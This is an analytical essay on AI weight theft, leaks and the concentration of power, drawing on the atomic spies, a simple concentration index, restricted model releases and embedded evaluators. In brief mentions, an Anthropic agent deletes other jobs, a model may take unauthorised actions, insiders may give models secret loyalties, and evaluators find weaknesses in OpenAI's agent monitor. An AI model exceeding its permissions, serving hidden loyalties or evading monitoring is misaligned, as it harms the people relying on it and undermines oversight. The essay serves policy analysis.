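| A company with American customers | Can seize local assets and bar local sales | Can cut off payments, suppliers and customers | Can stop devices that carry the model |
| A company that sells only at home but rents chips abroad | Can issue a judgment that it probably can't collect | Can put pressure on its foreign cloud providers | Can stop illegal shipments of chips |
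| A state agency on a closed network | Usually has to respect the state's immunity | Can sanction officials and contractors | Can stop illegal shipments of chips |

Whether these powers deter a thief depends on how much they can reach. Let R be the value of the assets and sales that a company would lose if governments acted, q the chance that they act, and B the benefit of stealing. The law deters the company if

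q × R > B

If the theft saves the company the $490 million that Grok 4's training cost, and governments act one time in four, R has to exceed about $2 billion to deter it. A manufacturer with customers around the world could easily have that much at stake, but a small start-up that sells only at home doesn't. For an intelligence agency, R is close to zero, and its government can make penalties more costly for the United States by retaliating. Just Security expects that China would restrict exports of critical minerals, so it recommends starting with milder penalties.

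## Would theft or leakage check the concentration of power?

If one company or government had by far the best AI, a theft or leak could shrink its lead and keep it from dominating everyone else, which others might welcome. Supporters of this idea can argue that a monopoly on a file others can copy is unlikely to last. They can also argue that a monopolist who expects to lose its position has a reason to behave well in the meantime, because it will later have to deal with the same rivals as equals.

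### The atomic spies

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is the best historical test, partly because one of the people who leaked the bomb's secrets seems to have wanted to end the monopoly. In 1944 Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory where the United States was building the bomb. In a statement published in 1997, he recalled being "worried about the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*. He said he had planned only to meet a Soviet agent briefly and reveal that the project existed.

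Hall did not admit to a specific act of espionage in the statement. But Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, the reporters who obtained it, concluded that he wrote a description of implosion, a new way of setting off a bomb, and that his former Harvard roommate took it to a Soviet officer in New York.

Other spies at Los Alamos included the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the engineer Oscar Seborer, whose role stayed hidden for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), who studied what the bomb's history can teach about similarly important technologies, calls Soviet spying a "dramatic success". He also covers cases where secrecy worked or backfired.

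The US nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. According to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, historians and Russian physicists agree that the spies saved the Soviet Union one to two years. MiGFlug sells flights in fighter jets, so it is a weak source. If the estimate is right, the monopoly would otherwise have lasted five to six years, and the spies shortened it by a fifth to a third.

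In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the Stanford historian David Holloway says Soviet physicists were good enough to have built a bomb without intelligence from spies, though probably more slowly. He doesn't estimate how much longer it would have taken. Houghton's University of Maryland dissertation reports that American experts had thought 1953 the earliest probable date, so the Soviet bomb came almost four years sooner than they expected. Spying explains only part of the error in their forecast.

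A bomb design resembles an AI company's algorithmic secrets more than its weights, because it is useless without the means to build the bomb. The Soviet Union copied the American plutonium design for its first bomb, but it still had to make the plutonium, and in August 1945 it didn't know where it would get enough uranium to do so. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, says the United States controlled 97% of the world's known uranium at the time. By 1951 the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them in mining and prospecting.

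Soviet scientists also found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, thought this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The uranium may therefore have saved about as much time as the lower estimate for all the spies together, though the two savings may overlap.

Some of the intelligence went unused for a long time. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but the German army was approaching the city and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Kurchatov later had to present stolen findings in meetings as his own suggestions to hide their source from colleagues, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Stalin made the bomb his top priority only after Hiroshima.

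### Did the expectation of a leak restrain the United States?

Spying ended the American nuclear monopoly sooner, but it can't have restrained the United States by making its leaders fear that loss, because they didn't know how much had leaked. Gordin finds that none of the American forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project and knew the most about the spying, told senators in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy.

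In 1947, nearly two years before the Soviet Union had a bomb, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov hinted that the atomic secret was no longer a secret. Gordin thinks such hints served to deter an American attack. If so, Soviet leaders hoped that a believable claim to have a copy would protect them almost as well as having one.

The United States didn't use the bomb against the Soviet Union during those four years, but that may be because it was demobilising and its people were tired of war. The monopoly also gave it less influence than one might expect. Holloway says Stalin took a hard line to deny Washington any diplomatic advantage, and the Soviet blockade of West Berlin began while only the United States had the bomb.

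Fear of leakage is more likely to influence AI developers, who know how exposed they are. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet withstand attacks by the most capable states. A company that believes this can't count on keeping sole possession of its best model, though it may respond by moving faster instead of more carefully.

### An illustration with three holders

A simple model shows when a copy spreads power out and when it concentrates it. Suppose three organisations, A, B and C, hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the world's computing power (the numbers are invented). Each one's power is the quality of its best AI model multiplied by its computing power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) likewise treat power as depending on both the capability of a country's AI and its number of chips.

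Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of everyone's shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃²

Here each s is one organisation's share of total power. H is 1 if one organisation has all the power and about 0.33 if three split it equally.

At first, only A has the best model, with a quality of 1. B's model has a quality of 0.5 and C's has 0.25. Their powers are then 50, 15 and 5, which are shares of 71%, 21% and 7%, so H is 0.56. The table shows how H changes when others get a copy of the best model, first with A as its owner, and then with C as its owner and A and B both at 0.5.

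| Owner of the best model | Who gets a copy | Power of A, B and C | Index (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody | 50, 15, 5 | 0.56 |
| A | B | 50, 30, 5 | 0.47 |
| A | C | 50, 15, 20 | 0.43 |
| A | Everyone | 50, 30, 20 | 0.38 |
| C | Nobody | 25, 15, 20 | 0.35 |
| C | A | 50, 15, 20 | 0.43 |
| C | B | 25, 30, 20 | 0.34 |
| C | Everyone | 50, 30, 20 | 0.38 |

When A owns the best model, every theft lowers the index. A public leak lowers it the most, to 0.38, which is the concentration of computing power. The index can't go lower, because once everyone has the same model, they differ only in computing power.

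When C owns the best model, that advantage partly makes up for its shortage of chips. If A steals the model, C loses the advantage and the index rises from 0.35 to 0.43. Even a public leak raises the index to 0.38, because A has the most chips to run the model on.

There is an exact rule for a single theft. Let T be the total power before the theft, x the thief's power and g the power the thief gains. The index falls if

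(x + g/2) / (T + g/2) < H

In words, a theft reduces concentration if the thief's share of power, counting half of what it will gain, is smaller than the index. When B steals from A, this share is 22.5/77.5, or 0.29, which is below the index of 0.56, so concentration falls. When A steals from C, it is 37.5/72.5, or 0.52, which is above the index of 0.35, so concentration rises.

C's position is plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from companies that also have other complementary assets. Those companies would probably not run stolen weights openly, since American courts could punish them. But a large state with plenty of chips and nothing to fear from American courts could be in A's position if it stole the weights of a smaller country's best developer.

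Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, doubts that even lawful sharing spreads power much. Atkinson, who was a lawyer at the open-model developer Ai2 until January 2025, argues that open-source AI hasn't broken up the small group of dominant companies and can reinforce existing power structures. He points to economies of scale, brand recognition and other advantages that downloading a model doesn't provide. His main aim is to show that open models deserve no special legal treatment, but his claim about power fits the lower half of the table.

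Any drop in the index after one theft is also temporary if A keeps improving its model, because B's copy becomes outdated. Suppose B was seven months behind before the theft, and its copy's quality relative to A's newest model falls steadily from 1 back to 0.5 over the next seven months. The index would then rise from 0.47 on the day of the theft to about 0.51 after three and a half months and 0.56 after seven. A wider gap would make a single theft worth more, but B would have to steal every new model to keep the index low.

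The index is a poor guide when a small amount of power is enough to do great damage. Around 1954 the Soviet Union had about a tenth as many nuclear weapons as the United States, which gives an index of 0.83, close to the 1 of a complete monopoly. But a few Soviet bombs on American cities would have been catastrophic, so the ability to drop them mattered far more than the ratio suggests. The same might be true of a model that could design a pandemic virus, since having ten times as many copies wouldn't protect the leader from an attack.

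### The effect depends on who takes the copy

Of the possible thieves, a rival state is the most likely to balance a leading country, since it has the chips and engineers to use the model. If B is such a state, stealing the model doubles its power and lowers the index from 0.56 to 0.47. The theft doesn't help that state's citizens, and if their government uses the copy for surveillance and censorship, it becomes more powerful relative to them. Power could therefore be more evenly spread between countries but more concentrated within one of them.

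The count also depends on who acts together. If A and C are companies in one country and their government can direct both, together they hold 79% of the power before B's theft and 65% after it. The index for the two countries falls from 0.66 to 0.54, so B's country has gained on its rival but is still clearly weaker.

If a criminal gang with a thousandth of the combined computing power of A, B and C stole A's model, the index would stay at 0.56. The gang would be too weak to restrain anyone, but it could still use the copy for fraud or break-ins. If it sold the copy to a government, the effect would be much the same as if that government had stolen the model.

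A public leak can reach people a spy would never share the weights with, such as researchers, small companies and citizens of poor countries. How far it spreads power depends on who can legally use the file and afford to run it. Mistral's leaked model, for example, came without a licence. If C obeys the law and B doesn't, a leak of A's model changes the index only as much as a theft by B would. Law-abiding users, the people defenders of leaks most want to help, may gain the least.

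An insider can choose who gets the copy. Hall apparently chose a foreign government, while the person who leaked LLaMA chose the public. Insiders can also concentrate power without moving the file. Davidson and his co-authors identified the leaders of AI projects as likely coup plotters. If the head of A secretly gave A's copies of the model a new task, the index would stay at 0.56, but control would pass from a company with a board and thousands of employees to one person.

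### A leak can speed up the race

A country that expects to lose its advantage might act more cautiously, or it might hurry to use the advantage before it disappears. According to Gordin, Soviet leaders kept quiet about their 1949 atomic test because they feared an announcement might provoke an American attack before they had enough bombs to answer it.

The United States responded to the Soviet test by developing a more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. President Truman announced the programme at the end of January 1950, five months after the test. Beria had not acted on his own scientists' proposal for a hydrogen bomb since the summer of 1949, but within about four weeks of Truman's announcement Stalin signed decrees to build one. Holloway puts the combined explosive power of American bombs at about 70 megatons in 1953 and thousands of megatons four years later.

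Without the spies, the race would probably have started a year or two later. Once it began, it depended on what each side could invent. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviet Union information about an early American hydrogen bomb design that turned out to be a dead end. One Soviet team received this intelligence. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who worked on another team without it, thought of the design that the Soviet Union tested first, in August 1953. He later defended his work partly by arguing that the world is safer with more than one nuclear power, much as Hall had believed in 1944.

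Secret leakage also does less to build trust than open disclosure might. Stalin knew about the American bomb before Truman hinted at it in July 1945, but neither government could discuss what the other knew. Holloway thinks Truman should have told Stalin plainly that both countries were working on the bomb and would need to talk about it after the war. He doubts this would have led to the close cooperation the physicist Niels Bohr hoped for, because Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway.

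### Investment, safeguards and secrecy

A developer that expects theft may also spend less on new models, because it would have less time to recover the cost of training while it alone has the model. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. To recover that in seven months, sole possession of the model would have to be worth $70 million a month. If a thief were likely to publish the model after two months, sole possession would have to be worth $245 million a month.

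Higher stakes of this kind favour companies that can make money without being the only ones with a model's weights, because they own chips or have millions of customers. Expected leakage could therefore drive out smaller developers and leave fewer, larger ones. But this danger is easy to exaggerate, since Anthropic's revenue has kept growing despite free near-copies of its models. A leak of its newest model would be a harsher test.

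Whoever takes a copy also escapes the owner's safeguards and bans, and a small calculation shows what this could mean for dangerous models. Suppose a sole holder has a 5% chance per year of seriously abusing its power, and that sharing the model widely would remove this risk. Suppose also that each new holder has a 0.1% chance per year of using it in a catastrophic attack. With n holders, the yearly chance of at least one attack is

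1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of an attack in any given year reaches about 5% at 51 holders, and beyond that number, wide access is more dangerous than the monopoly. With 5,000 holders, an attack is almost certain each year. If each holder's yearly chance of causing an attack were one in a million, 5,000 holders would create a risk of only 0.5%, and the monopoly would be more dangerous. These numbers are made up, but people who disagree about leaks often disagree about the chance per holder, which is probably far higher for biological weapons than for most other uses.

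Lastly, victims of theft may respond by publishing less, trusting fewer employees and asking their government for help, which can concentrate knowledge in fewer hands. Gekker and colleagues report that the experts they consulted ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important AI security priority.

### Should weights spread to rivals, to everyone or to nobody?

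Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want to keep weights, like nuclear material, away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They consider security that could withstand a superpower "implausible" and think developers should instead aim to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, such as an employee who believes everyone should have the model.

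Hendrycks and colleagues think the public release of dangerous weights may be worse than their theft by a rival state. A government has cities, an economy and data centres to lose, so other governments can deter it from using a stolen model in the worst ways. Terrorist groups are harder to deter because they have much less to lose. The calculation above supports their view for any model that could help a small group kill millions of people.

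Strong security may protect a monopoly by making weights harder to steal, but the plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't rely on theft to prevent one. They expect that if a country tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks on training to strikes on data centres. Rivals could threaten a data centre without having a copy of the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

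The threat of sabotage is a better check on power between superpowers than within them. A threat from Beijing might stop an American president or company from dominating China, but it wouldn't protect American citizens from them. Small countries that can't sabotage anything would also depend on the superpowers' restraint. And sabotage can escalate into war, which stealing weights is less likely to cause.

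Artzi lists a plurality of models, less concentrated power, and a lower risk that everyone comes to depend on a single way of thinking among the important arguments for openness. Open models are also easier to run on people's own devices, which helps protect their autonomy and privacy. This partly answers the objection that copies mostly help whoever has the most chips. A newspaper examining leaked government records needs a capable model that the government can't switch off, but it doesn't need as much computing power as the government.

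Mark Zuckerberg gave another argument for openness when Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He said that foreign adversaries are good at espionage and that stealing a model is fairly easy, so a world of closed models would leave the best ones with a few large companies and those adversaries, while start-ups and universities went without. If he is right, theft gives copies to the wrong people, and publishing the weights is fairer. But publishing also gives the weights to the terrorists whom Hendrycks and colleagues fear, and Artzi himself grants that leaving a pistol on the table differs from locking it in a cabinet.

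The two positions are closer on models that aren't dangerous, because the case against release rests on what a small group could do with the weights. A leak of such a model could spread power with little added danger, though its owner would bear the loss. The positions conflict most over models that could help with mass killing, because sharing the weights widely enough to weaken a monopoly also gives more people the means to attack.

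Few people openly recommend theft by a rival state, yet it may limit an American lead more than either plan would. Hendrycks and colleagues tolerate theft because they think developers can't stop it, and they rely on the threat of sabotage as the main check. But the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted want the United States to deter both theft and sabotage. If it did that while its rivals were still behind, it would remove both checks on its own lead.

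## Does stronger protection of weights concentrate power further?

Strong security keeps a model's weights away from thieves, but also from people who might check how the owner uses them. With weak security, the thief most likely to get through is a powerful state. OpenAI and Anthropic may currently have both problems. If their defences really are at about SL3, they stop criminals and small companies but probably not China's intelligence services, so a rival state with plenty of chips might get a copy while the public gets none.

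Better defences would also keep out the state and leave the model with a few people whom outsiders can't observe. *AGI and World Government*, a note from Forethought, which researches advanced AI, describes the extreme case. If AI speeds up its own development enough, the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can) might become a world government in practice.

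### Fewer people in the room

According to Gupta, Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger protection would mean giving fewer employees access to the weights. Fewer people could then leak the model, but fewer could also report its misuse. If each person who knows of an abuse has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is over 99% when 500 people know and 26% when 30 do. Likewise, if a foreign intelligence service has raised each person's chance of leaking the weights to 1%, cutting the group from 500 to 30 lowers the risk of a leak from over 99% to 26%.

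A company can avoid part of this trade-off by restricting who can copy the weights without restricting who can know what the model is doing. It could let 30 people access the weights and 500 read the records of how staff use the model. But secrecy rules usually cover both. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, think OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

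Secrecy also limits outside research. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities often get limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define that term.

Developers that need protection from spies also move closer to their own government's security services. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and by then every American intelligence agency was using the leading companies' models, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that the NSA's December 2026 warning about encryption followed private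 disclosures from AI companies that an American official declined to name. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had heard the details but couldn't share them yet. There is a good reason for this secrecy, because publishing a flaw before anyone has repaired it helps attackers, but it means that for some time a few companies and officials know of weaknesses in systems that everyone else relies on.

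A company's own staff can also use models that nobody can buy. Anthropic used unreleased Claude models for its latest cryptographic findings, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI saw failures that its pre-release tests had missed, and suspended access. This is a good reason to try a model internally before selling it, but every extra check lengthens the period in which only insiders have it.

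At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a three-month gap between internal use and sale amounts to about 3.5 points, less than half the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap would matter far more if AI were doing the research. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about 50 times faster, so three months bring about twelve and a half years of ordinary progress.

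### Whom did the restricted releases shut out?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't put it on general sale. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, all headquartered in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It limited access because the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted defenders to start repairs before other developers had similar models, and said it needed better safeguards before it could sell such models widely.

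Anthropic and about 50 partners used the head start to find more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by 22 May, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, progress depended on how fast people could verify and fix the flaws.

The restriction kept the model from criminals, but also from small software firms, most governments and independent researchers. Anthropic decided who counted as a defender. It included Google, a direct competitor, but Google could only query the model and never received the weights. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would get access if they met the company's security requirements. A week later, after a nine-week wait, the public got access to Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, while Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for a small group. Axios' *Anthropic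 releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted the quick reversal.

The US government then shut out far more people than Anthropic had. On 12 June it ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. According to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specifics about the security concern, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the government hadn't published the order.

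Fable 5 returned worldwide about two weeks later, after what *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls a fragile truce. Mythos 5 came back first for a set of American organisations that the government had approved. A company running its own copy of an open-weight model would have had no interruption. When the weights sit only on a developer's servers, whoever can give that developer orders can cut off every user.

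OpenAI restricted one set of abilities instead of a whole model. Its *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines such a model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step. The company planned to sell Astra widely but limit advanced security work to a small group of testers, then extend it to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the extra safety work was meant to stop malicious users from abusing the model and to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions itself.

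This shut out security professionals who weren't among the testers, and OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. The company also had money at stake in choosing whom to admit. Fortune (2026) reports that it sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer.

Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, and Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, are the same underlying model. Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%, so people without access to Mythos lose little except in cybersecurity and biology. Such a narrow restriction concentrates much less power than withholding the whole model, although the developer still decides whom to trust.

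### One national project or several?

Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have to take charge of the most advanced AI work. He thought that no start-up could protect its weights from China, and that such power would be safer with an elected government, which has courts and a military chain of command, than with a company's chief executive. In his view, the companies might still take part as contractors.

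The most careful reply is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note. It accepts that a single project would have fewer security systems for an attacker to break, more money for defence and direct help from the government. Suppose three equally advanced projects each face an independent 10% chance of theft per year. The chance that at least one has its weights stolen in a given year is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so a single project is safer if its own yearly risk is below that.

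Forethought thinks a single national project might well face a higher risk of theft, because it would provoke earlier and more serious attacks. If it were very large, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to protect weights better against weaker thieves than against China, which would respond by trying harder.

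A single project protects poorly against abuse by insiders. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and no pressure to sell its best model. Forethought also warns that a single project could more easily hide secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve one person or group without telling anyone. The government could reduce these risks by letting other companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by limiting the project's legal powers. But the project's leaders might ignore or reverse such rules once they had enough power, whereas they couldn't get rid of a competitor that way.

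Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be bad overall, with great uncertainty. Two of its judgements explain much of its disagreement with Aschenbrenner. It thinks the government could provide or require strong security at several companies, though its researchers say they aren't security experts. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do, so they worry relatively more about who controls the AI. Someone who thought a race between companies was much more dangerous could reasonably prefer one project.

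There is no AI project of this kind to learn from. The Manhattan Project was a single government programme, and several spies still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. In 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI studied American data centres and warned that their weaknesses could doom a national AI project from the start, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. Gladstone described one attack, costing as little as $20,000, that could disable a $2 billion site for six months to a year. Many key components come from China, and would whether there were one national project or several companies. Requiring strong security at several companies seems better for now, because it offers much of the protection without removing the competitors.

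### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

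Embedding outside evaluators in a company does nothing to stop theft and adds a few people who could leak. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. METR (2026) also describes sorting what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. During the negotiations, the two companies discussed having employees watch evaluators as they worked, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. To judge a risk, an evaluator may need information that the company regards as a trade secret.

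OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave. Apollo's six-person team will stay for four months and can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages, and none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting the White House Accord, but the three dismissed researchers say the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

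This kind of access finds technical faults. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version to match the changes METR had discussed. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee finished three weeks of testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and METR reports that they found several new weaknesses. These reviews concern how models behave, so they might uncover a secret loyalty during training, but most of the agreed work would not cover a chief executive who openly gave the company's models an improper task.

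The evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator although the two already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter. The Decoder reports that in June Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw models. A legal duty would be harder for a company to abandon, but it would give the government another way to control access without giving anyone a way to check the government.

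### Rules against one person directing the weights

Anthropic already requires two people to approve access to its weights, so an intelligence service trying to steal them has to recruit two employees instead of one. But the rule doesn't limit what an executive can tell the company's running copies to do, because instructing a model doesn't require access to its weights.

A stricter rule would require the stored weights to be encrypted and the key split among several people. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to split a key so that, for example, any three of five people can rebuild it and any two learn nothing about it. If a conspirator has a 10% chance of winning over each keyholder, and the five decide independently, the chance of winning over at least three is about 0.9%. But if the chief executive appoints the keyholders and can dismiss them, persuading the chief executive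 may be enough.

Control of the key also stops mattering once the servers have decrypted the weights and are running the model. To prevent abuse, more than one person would have to approve large new tasks, changes to the model's training and the removal of its safeguards. An independent party would also need records of what the copies did. Anthropic lacked such records when one of its agents deleted other jobs.

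Nuclear weapons are the best-known precedent for two-person rules. American launch crews need at least two officers to fire a missile, which protects against a rogue officer, but the president alone can order the launch. Two-person rules at an AI company would have the same gap unless they also applied to its leaders, perhaps by giving one of the keys to a court or an outside body.

### Releasing older weights after a delay

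Forethought also suggests that a leading project could be required to sell other projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If algorithmic efficiency and training budgets each triple every year, effective computing power grows ninefold a year, so a model trained with a tenth of the best model's effective computing power would be about a year old.

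Giving everyone the leader's weights after a delay of D months would make theft less attractive, because no rival would ever be more than D months behind. In the simple model of theft, the gain from one stolen copy would then be at most D²/2. For a rival 14 months behind, the gain falls from 98 to 72 with a one-year delay, or to 18 with a six-month delay. The newest model would still be worth stealing, and insiders could still misuse it. But outsiders would have a capable model of their own and could search the older weights for secret loyalties.

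A one-year delay would change very little now, because the best open-weight models trail the leaders by four to seven months. xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, a year after releasing the model, and by then people could already download better ones. The delay would start to matter if the main open-weight developers stopped publishing their weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark, or if one company got far ahead of the rest.

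Publishing the weights of a model like Fable 5.2 would be dangerous. It is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with safeguards added, so anyone with the weights could remove its refusals and use the hacking and biology skills that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. Delaying publication gives defenders time to repair software but doesn't make knowledge of dangerous viruses any safer. Forethought also suggests making the leading company sell cheap access to models close to its best. That would keep the safeguards in place, but customers would depend on servers that the government could order the company to switch off, as it did in June.
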